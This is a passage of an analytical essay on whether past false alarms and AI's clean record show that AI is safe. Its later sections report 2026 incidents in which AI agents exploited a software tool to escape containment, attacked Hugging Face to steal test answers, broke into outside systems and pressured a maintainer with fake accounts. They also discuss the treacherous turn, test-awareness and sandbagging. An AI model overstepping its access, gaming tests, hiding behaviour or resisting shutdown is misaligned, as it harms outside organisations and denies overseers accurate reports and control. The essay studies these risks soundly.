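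Leaded petrol's record looked clean because hardly anyone was checking it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how the head of the US Public Health Service asked in 1922 whether the additive was safe. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had collected any data. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. For decades afterwards, most of the research came from the industry or scientists it paid. Governments began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

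A clean record is therefore evidence of safety only if enough time has passed for the harm to appear and someone would have noticed it. Both histories support F1, the premise that a danger can remain throughout a clean record. They can't show how often warnings come true, because the agency chose only hazards that it already knew to be real. It invited industry representatives to submit cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but judged none of the cases suitable. Some representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples, but did not accept an invitation to present the best half-dozen.

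### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency tried to fill this gap in a second volume in 2013. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies. They classed only four as genuine false alarms, meaning that a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

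| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government acted on it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Swine flu was the most dramatic of the four. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and three popular theories about the timing of flu epidemics suggested that another was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths. Regulators also required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it doesn't in people.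 The other two cases were restrictions on irradiating food and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

People who favour precaution picked the 14 histories in the first volume, but most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of precaution, who had a strong incentive to choose examples that supported their view. It is therefore embarrassing for the critics that their examples included real hazards such as damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

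The suspicion is more reasonable when applied to how Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm. Cox argued, for example, that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

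Their standard also makes it very hard to classify a warning as a false alarm. Showing that a product is harmless takes a lot of evidence, so a safe one can stay in the "uncertain" group for decades. They put genetically modified organisms there, although the National Academies' later report on engineered crops was reassuring.

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often precaution leads to needless regulation, whereas R1, the premise that the warnings failed, is about whether the warnings were right. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false warning, but it isn't one of their four because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were mistaken, adding them to the four would give 15 false warnings and 28 true ones, so about a third would be false. If the 32 uncertain cases were also false, the share would rise to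 63%.

Even if all 88 cases were sorted correctly, we could not use them to work out how often warnings in general are false. A warning got onto the list only if somebody had called it a false alarm, so warnings that everyone accepts are missing. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but they did not count the ignored warnings in a comparable way.

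### A list made before the answers were known

A smaller study avoids much of this problem. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book on public controversies about technology. A generation later the sociologist Allan Mazur checked 31 of its cases, all from 1948 to 1971, against what scientists had since learned. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Lawless had chosen the cases because they were controversial, when the truth about many was still unclear, so hindsight was less likely to influence the selection.

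On these figures, 42% of the warnings were false. If the 31 cases were a random sample of such controversies, the overall share of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, so false alarms and true warnings were both common even allowing for sampling error.

Mazur also looked for ways to tell true warnings from false ones early. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often right when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Unusual efforts to get publicity didn't help predict whether a warning was right. These results are hard to apply to AI, because some of the people warning about extinction are leading scientists, but they are making forecasts rather than reporting routine findings.

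People can disagree even about how to classify a single old case, such as the 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists it first among its examples, and Resources also calls it a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as uncertain.

Both counts mainly cover threats to health and the environment. They are a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because other warnings were wrong. But they provide little evidence about the chance of human extinction, because hardly any of the warnings concerned it.

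### Failed predictions of doom

People who are sceptical about AI risk often have failed predictions of larger disasters in mind. Books attacking prophets of doom go back at least to John Maddox's *The Doomsday Syndrome* in 1972. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023, which is roughly what happened. That person might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state would be the cause. In fact, regulation made the plants uneconomical, and life otherwise went on much as before.

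This is a useful warning against assuming that a surprising change must have a dramatic cause. But such examples are a biased measure of how often dire predictions fail, as the histories of asbestos and lead are, because the people who collect them are looking for failures. Whether a prediction failed can also depend on its wording. Landau-Taylor's list of past apocalypses includes the fear, after 1918, of another industrial war. That war came and killed tens of millions of people, so the prediction failed only if it was that civilisation would end.

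Predictions of human extinction are a special case, because nobody would be left to list one that came true. A list on which every such prediction failed is therefore not surprising in itself. Humanity's survival can still be evidence that the danger was small, as the dispute over the anthropic shadow showed.

### The Year 2000 problem

The European Environment Agency's first volume mentions the Y2K bug as a possible false alarm. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so people feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read the date as 1900 and fail. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* cites estimates that preparations cost $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong, and the economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". Sceptics said there had never been much danger, and the people who had repaired the software said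 they had averted a disaster.

American politicians generally took the second view. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, is subtitled "Crisis Averted". According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), the chairman of a House subcommittee argued that the government's $8 billion had been well spent because private companies, which could not afford to waste money, had also spent heavily. This argument is weak because companies can all make the same mistake, particularly if their managers fear lawsuits.

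The preparedness paradox applies to Y2K too, but differences in preparation between countries provided something close to a test. Quiggin reports that, just before 1 January 2000, most observers thought large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed the problem but expected dire results elsewhere. Travel advisories told people to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia. Nothing dire happened there, and *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, in The Irish Times, notes that Russia and China had few problems despite spending little. If each unprepared country had faced an independent 50% chance of serious disruption, the chance that Italy, Russia and China would all escape it would have been only 1 in 8.

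The test was imperfect because countries that had prepared less may also have relied less on computers, or benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the Senate committee's chairman says the press underreported problems abroad because people were embarrassed to admit them. Still, problems that could be hidden were smaller than the collapse people had feared.

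Specialists who met afterwards also had trouble explaining why so little went wrong. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports that some of them had expected few disruptions, but nobody had expected fewer than occurred. Fewer computers built into other equipment were vulnerable than people had feared, and some organisations avoided trouble by switching to manual operation.

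The Y2K fault was most likely real, but the danger of a general collapse was much smaller than many people believed. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most of the spending unproductive or at least misdirected. According to a retrospective in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, serious disruption could have occurred without the repairs made in the last six months before 2000. Both could be right if a small part of the work prevented most of the harm.

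*Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) compares Y2K spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. That is a fair point, but insurance can still cost too much. If there was a 10% chance of disaster, spending $400 billion to prevent it made financial sense only if the disaster would have cost at least $4 trillion.

AI is unlikely to offer as clear a test as the Year 2000 problem, which had a known fault and a fixed date, and for which some countries had done little to prepare. Nobody knows when, if ever, an AI system might escape human control, and if one escaped permanently, careful countries might suffer along with careless ones.

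### The reference class problem

To estimate the probability of an AI disaster from past cases, we have to choose which cases to count. The chosen group is called the *reference class*. AI belongs to many such groups, and the estimate can vary greatly depending on which one is used, a difficulty known as the *reference class problem*.

Suppose someone counts five technologies that people once feared might end the world: nuclear weapons, particle colliders, recombinant DNA, molecular nanotechnology and mirror life. None has caused human extinction. The rule of succession, which adds one to the number of extinctions and two to the number of technologies, gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next such technology will. Someone else counts 200 technologies of all kinds, none of which has caused extinction, and gets 1 in 202. The first estimate is about 29 times the second, although the two people agree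 about every historical fact.

| Reference class | Members | Estimated chance for the next member |
|---|---|---|
| Feared technologies that people have actually built | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Technologies that people feared might end the world | 5 | 1 in 7 |
| Technologies of all kinds | 200 | 1 in 202 |
| A longer list of technologies of all kinds | 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 |

None of these is a serious estimate of the danger from AI. When nothing on a list has caused extinction, the rule's estimate depends only on the length of the list and the rule's starting assumption of a 1 in 2 chance of disaster. The other common starting assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, produces estimates of 1 in 12 for the five technologies and 1 in 402 for the 200. Both are roughly half the earlier estimates, so the two lists still give very different results.

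The larger class has more data, but most of it is irrelevant. AI Impacts says it is hard to imagine how solar panels or ballpoint pens could threaten human existence. Adding a thousand harmless inventions to the list would lower the estimated risk from AI, even though we would have learned nothing about AI. Similarly, watching more vans cross a bridge does not show whether it can carry a heavy lorry.

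The smaller class is more relevant, but it also has problems. Nobody has built mirror life or the nanotechnology that people feared, so neither counts as a trial. Leaving them out raises the estimate to 1 in 5. Nuclear weapons are not a completed trial either, because they could still cause a catastrophe. Grouping technologies by whether people feared them is also odd, since fear matters only if it is related to the danger.

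People also tend to restrict technologies that frighten them. AI Impacts cites biological weapons, which treaties ban, and the genetic modification of humans, which one researcher in China attempted before the authorities arrested him. Restrictions don't always work. The Soviet Union, for example, developed biological weapons after promising not to. Still, feared technologies have a good record partly because people restrained them. Someone who uses that record to predict what AI will do assumes that people will restrain AI too, which is part of R3.

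A good reference class should group cases by features that affect the outcome, such as whether a technology can copy itself or resist attempts to stop it. It should include only cases with real exposure to the risk, and people should choose it before they count the disasters. These requirements make the class more relevant but also smaller. No machine is yet more capable than humans at everything, so a class of such machines has no track record.

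Some people argue from the history of species or the usual pace of change rather than from past technologies, as the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that predicting AI from the past to support scepticism "stands on shaky ground". The same objection applies to predicting disaster from past conquests and extinctions.

Someone who can't decide between the classes could average their estimates, but any serious doubt about the larger, more reassuring class raises the average a good deal. Equal weights on 1 in 7 and 1 in 202 give 7.4%. Even if the smaller class gets a weight of only 10%, the result is 1.9%, nearly four times the estimate from the larger class alone. Most of that increase comes from the pessimistic starting assumption behind the 1 in 7, so it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

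No general rule identifies one correct comparison class. The choice matters less as people learn more about the particular case, because detailed evidence can outweigh a poor starting estimate. An engineer who has inspected a bridge doesn't need to know how often bridges fail in general. With AI, the detailed evidence is hard to interpret, so two reasonable people can start with very different estimates and continue to disagree.

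### Worrying most about what is hardest to analyse

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that this lack of clarity may explain why people who study existential risk worry so much about AI. When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, it can be reasonable to give it something like a 10% chance of being real. If they could then investigate it thoroughly, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Over time they stop worrying about most of the threats they can analyse but remain worried about the ones they can't.

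Climate change is much easier to analyse than AI risk. Scientists have reasonably reliable climate models, and they can study how people and other species coped with past changes in temperature. For AI, the evidence Garfinkel lists is loose analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and the single example of evolution producing human intelligence. Even if the risk from AI were small, it is hard to see how this evidence could make anyone confident of that. He also notes that Toby Ord, who ranks AI among the greatest existential risks in *The Precipice*, calls the case for it the most speculative in the book.

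This looks like an argument for worrying less about AI, but Garfinkel says that it isn't one. A person can expect that clearer thinking would probably reduce their concern and still be right to remain concerned, because there is a small chance that it would greatly increase it. Suppose someone puts a risk at 10%. Investigation has a 90% chance of lowering that to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is

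0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

The estimate should therefore stay at 10% until someone does the investigation. If nobody can do it, AI may remain one of the main worries after other fears have faded, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The argument depends on 10% being a sensible starting estimate, and the record of false alarms can help test that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have investigated 20 possible threats to humanity and found all of them to be false. If the threats were independent and each had a 10% chance of being real, the probability of that result would be 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 82%. The result would therefore be about 7 times as likely under the lower starting estimate, which would be a reason to lower the estimate even for threats that nobody has managed to analyse.

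This may be the best use of failed predictions in the reassurance argument, but it has two weaknesses. Somebody would have to collect the 20 cases fairly, without leaving out threats that proved real. And the threats people have analysed might be less dangerous, on average, than the ones they haven't. A new kind of agent could be hard both to analyse and to control because nobody can predict what it will do.

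Garfinkel also thinks that different starting points explain much of the disagreement about AI. Some people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as if they started with a probability near 50% and needed evidence to lower it. Garfinkel and others start with a low probability and need evidence to raise it. He isn't surprised that estimates of the risk vary so widely, since it is unclear how to choose a starting probability for something so new.

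## What the absence of an AI catastrophe shows so far

As of December 2026, AI had not caused a catastrophe. Examining this record does not require choosing a comparison class, but how much it proves depends on which systems produced it and on what stopped the failures that did occur.

### Four years of mass use

More than a billion people use AI, but the number of users does little to lower the estimated yearly risk of catastrophe. Heavy use makes each exchange look safer, but it also gives a disaster more opportunities to happen. Suppose people have had a trillion exchanges with AI systems, none of which led to a catastrophe. The rule of three puts the risk below 3 in a trillion per exchange. If people have another trillion exchanges next year, a risk at that limit would still mean a 95% chance of catastrophe during the year.

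It makes more sense to count years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so mass use began about four years ago. By the same 5% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53%, and very few people think the risk is near that high.

AI systems also became more capable over those four years, so the years weren't repeated trials of the same system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, spent five months building its hardest simulated cyberattack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in just over five hours, and that AISI called the progress since April 2026 "striking". Years of safe chatting with weaker models don't show that stronger ones are safe. Most users also ask for help with writing or code, which gives a system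 little opportunity to escape control.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against some fears. Developers have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, and anyone who expected the first few to cause a catastrophe should now be less worried. But most signatories were asking for caution and hadn't predicted that the next model would cause a disaster.

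### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

AI companies use the reassurance argument too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its Claude models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment running through all their behaviour, and cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason. The report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with earlier ones would be a poor guide.

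Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but redacted nothing.

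Limited capability is a different explanation from the two in R3. It means that R2 fails, because systems that can't cause a catastrophe don't expose anyone to the danger. Limited capability is a good reason not to fear the models of July 2026, but that reason weakens as models become more capable.

METR's second review suggests that the margin was already shrinking. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The reviewers had much more access to private data this time, and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

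### The incidents of 2026

No AI catastrophe has occurred so far, but less serious incidents have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases by May 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

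The best-known incident became public in July. OpenAI was training and testing models that it never intended to release, and it had given the agents neither internet access nor a way to communicate. They gained both by exploiting a weakness in a tool for installing software. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* puts the number of agents that communicated at 1,200. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

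Anthropic searched its own records and found smaller incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet.

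AISI also had an incident, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that agents tried to persuade a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that one agent used fake accounts to pressure the volunteer, who refused.

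These tests also show that pooling results from different systems can be misleading. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents exceeded their instructions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine such runs to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all. The rate was therefore 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models combined.

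### Catches or near misses?

An incident is reassuring if a safeguard stopped it and would probably stop a worse one too. If the harm was small for some other reason, the incident was a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley found at NASA that people easily mistake near misses for successes.

By this standard the OpenAI incident was a near miss. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The agents used the installation tool so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI's security staff investigated and locked the tool, but didn't grasp the scale of the problem. The damage was limited largely because the agents were looking for test answers. The containment would also have failed if they had been pursuing something more dangerous.

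AISI's incident is harder to classify because the volunteer's refusal stopped the malicious code, but AISI hadn't planned to rely on a stranger's judgement as a safeguard.

Tests have also caught a problem before release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI accepted a delay despite fierce competition, which counts against F4, the premise that decision-makers are dropping precautions. But withholding a model from the public wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved models meant only for internal use.

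How people responded afterwards is also evidence about F4. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Both organisations acted as if a disaster had almost happened, rather than as if the system had worked. But OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to one week of the two-month episode. A member of Congress said he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. For the same reason, the industry's overall record may be missing incidents.

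Anthropic's first search for past incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is good evidence that blatant break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about well-hidden ones. When METR used AI to analyse the OpenAI incident, its chief scientist found the AI "very credulous" about the reasons the rogue agents gave for their actions.

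### Faulty set-ups or faulty models?

Some people blame the incidents on the test environments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement Anthropic later walked back. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm say they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit.

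Help Net Security describes how three Claude models behaved after a faulty network setting let them reach the internet and there were signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached live systems and kept attacking. The second, Mythos 5, noted that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. The newest concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The network setting can't easily account for such different responses, but the three situations may have differed in other ways. If the difference does come from the models, it is encouraging that the newest behaved best.

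Whether an AI system has aims of its own matters less than it seems to, because a system without them can still do great damage if it pursues a task with too few limits. AISI thought the deception in its tests was a by-product of pursuing the assigned task. The Breakthrough Journal article agrees that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible harm. Whether a system has its own aims matters more to the fear that it will behave well for years while waiting for a chance to act on them.

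### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described that possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the *treacherous turn*. It takes four steps:

1. An AI system ends up with aims that conflict with its developers' aims.
2. It becomes capable enough to work out that they would correct it or shut it down if they knew.
3. It therefore cooperates while it is weak, so its developers trust it and give it more to do.
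4. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own aims openly.

The system only needs to be able to plan, not to be malicious. Bostrom also imagined that beforehand, as robots and driverless vehicles became smarter, they would have fewer accidents, and people would conclude that smarter AI is safer. They could answer anyone who still objected by pointing to a long history of alarmists who had been wrong. In his story, nobody is ready, partly because people accept this reassuring argument.

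If an AI system can tell what its examiners want to see, it may change its behavior during tests and make the results misleading. This is worse than the ordinary threshold problem, because a bridge can't deliberately sag less when engineers measure it.

Good behaviour from a weak system is some evidence about a strong one, although people sometimes conclude that it is none. It would be no evidence only if a system with conflicting aims were certain to hide them perfectly. If the system might slip, each year without a slip is some evidence against such aims. Perfect concealment from the start would also require the first system with conflicting aims to be an expert liar already, and it seems more likely that clumsy liars would come first.

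That is roughly what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents concealed their cheating but left some 70,000 notes and messages that investigators could read. A catastrophe without earlier signs of trouble therefore looks less plausible than it did in 2014. The worry now is how developers respond to such signs. Retraining a model until its visible misbehaviour stops may remove the cause, or it may teach the model to hide the misbehaviour.

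Nor does Bostrom's argument show how probable the first step is. Like the levees, it supports F1 but leaves F3 to other evidence.

### Models that notice tests

Step 3 works only if a system can recognise when people are checking it, and current models often can. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

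Anthropic's narrower measure counts only cases where a model's internal activity suggests that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

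An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a model with bad aims misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it doesn't suspect a test, and a model with good aims never misbehaves. If the bad model can't recognise tests, it has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. Someone who started at even odds and saw a model pass all 20 would then put the probability of bad aims at 11%. But if the bad model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, it has a 92% chance of passing all 20, and the probability of bad aims falls only from 50% to 48%.

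The example assumes that a bad model would behave well whenever it noticed a test. But a model that notices a test and behaves well isn't necessarily pretending, just as a driver who spots a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. A model can also cause harm by wrongly believing it is in a test, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook a real company's systems for part of a simulation. Some bad behaviour in tests may therefore come from models that treat the situation as a game and would be more careful if they thought it was real.

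In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's concern that a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Sandbagging would undermine METR's reassurance in particular, because METR bases it on the models' limited capabilities.

XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results, and their predictions differ only for situations in which the models don't suspect a test.

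One way around the problem is to monitor models while they do real work. Companies often have a second AI system read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it produces as it plans. In May 2026 AISI warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If that continues, a clean record will become less informative even if the models don't get worse, because people will be less likely to notice problems.

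### Would people notice and intervene?

Optimists reply that there will be warnings before a catastrophe and that people will act on them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. On this argument, people can prevent the disaster because a superintelligence would have to pass several points at which they could stop it before it could threaten humanity. People would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off.

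Versions of the argument differ in which checkpoint they rely on. The psychologist Steven Pinker relies on the first, and says that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors stress that an AI would need people to keep it supplied, and so would have a reason to preserve them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from misuse.)

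Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the first comes too late, because by then a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. These possibilities are reasonable, but they follow partly from how "superintelligence" is defined. If it means something far better than humans at virtually everything, it will naturally defeat any human precaution. That definition doesn't tell us whether the systems developers actually build will have all these abilities at once, before anyone reacts.

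Their case about the first checkpoint is stronger because it doesn't assume such powers. People can use that checkpoint only if they recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. But new abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little of how their models work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

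The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI went two months without recognising a problem inside its own company, and AISI didn't expect any model to solve its hardest test so soon. But OpenAI also withheld a model that failed its tests, and AISI stopped its riskiest work. Organisations seem able to recognise problems, but not reliably. These events were less of a test of cooperation, because each organisation was dealing with its own systems and nobody had to persuade a competitor to stop.

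The argument's conclusion, that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, is also weaker than the one optimists need. Most people who worry about AI already accept it, since they would otherwise have little reason to warn anyone. To be reassuring, the argument would have to show that people probably *will* prevent a catastrophe, which is R3 again.

### "AI is different"

In 2026 some sceptics complained more generally that believers in AI risk can dismiss any precedent by saying that AI is different. According to these sceptics, believers put superintelligence in a class of its own, so no track record applies to it, and assume that enough intelligence will overcome any practical obstacle. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, believers can always say that it differs from a past case in whichever way suits their argument. They don't count the good behaviour of today's models as evidence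 either, so the sceptics conclude that no observation could change a believer's mind. The sceptics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people should have little faith in armchair predictions about a machine that nobody has seen.

This is a fair criticism of some arguments, including part of Swoboda and colleagues' reply about switching off a superintelligence. But the last point also counts against confident predictions of safety.

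The best answer is that people can explain how some of the differences work. Nobody could have explained how electricity or television would automate all mental work, but people can explain how AI would, and they can measure progress toward it. Researchers have also measured how often AI models detect that they are being tested, which a levee cannot do. This is the kind of critical disanalogy that Bartha's account requires, because a model that can detect tests may have a good record without being safe. The claim that AI is different deserves little weight on its own, but it deserves a good deal when someone can say which difference matters, how it works and what evidence would show that it is absent.

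The theory behind the treacherous turn predicts that AI systems will seek resources and resist shutdown because doing so is useful for almost any aim. Sceptics can also argue that if no model has sought unlimited power, that is some evidence against the theory. They are right, but the Hugging Face incident complicates the argument. OpenAI's agents acquired passwords and access to more computers because these helped them get the test answers. This falls far short of a general drive for power, but it is a small-scale example of what the theory predicts.

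### Observations that would count against each side

Probability theory limits how much either side can explain away. If finding a piece of evidence would raise a person's estimate of a danger, then looking for it and not finding it must lower the estimate at least a little. Someone who wouldn't lower it at all can't treat a discovery as confirmation. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 10% chance that researchers will catch a model secretly working against its developers next year, which would raise the estimate to 50%. If researchers look properly and find nothing, the estimate must fall to about 17%.

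The same rule applies to sceptics. If they would attribute any incident to bad programming, they can't take reassurance from a year without incidents, because they had already decided that incidents aren't evidence about the danger.

More specific observations could move a reasonable person a long way:

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Models behave much worse once researchers stop them from noticing tests | Reassurance from good test results |
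| An agent copies itself or resists correction when its task gives it no reason to | The view that the incidents were only faulty set-ups or overeager problem-solving |
| Auditors reliably catch models that colleagues have secretly trained to hide bad aims, then find nothing in released models | F3, as far as it depends on hidden aims |
| Highly capable agents have real opportunities to take lasting control, over many years, and don't use them | F3 more generally |
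| Companies repeatedly delay profitable models because of safety tests | F4 |

Researchers can work on the first and third of these now with little risk to anyone. The fourth would be the most convincing evidence of safety, but people could get it only by giving AI systems the opportunities that people are worried about.

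## When an unproved danger justifies precaution

People have to decide how to treat advanced AI before anyone can prove that it is safe or dangerous. Suppose the cases of levees, nanotechnology and recombinant DNA together show only that nobody can rule out serious harm from AI. That might be reason enough to restrict AI, depending on how bad the harm would be and what people would lose because of the restrictions.

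### Harm, evidence and remedy

A *precautionary principle* is a rule under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found that every version has the same three parts: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity causes it, and a remedy.

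The most quoted version of the precautionary principle comes from the declaration that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread Conference in the United States. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described an even stronger one to criticise it, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for deciding when to prepare for the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses all four.

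| Version | Kind of harm | Level of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Incomplete proof of cause and effect | Take precautions, and make the people proposing the activity prove that it is safe |
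| Sunstein's strong version | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculation is enough | Regulate, even at high cost |
| Gardiner | Unacceptable outcomes | A realistic threat whose probability nobody can estimate reliably | Choose the option with the least bad worst case |

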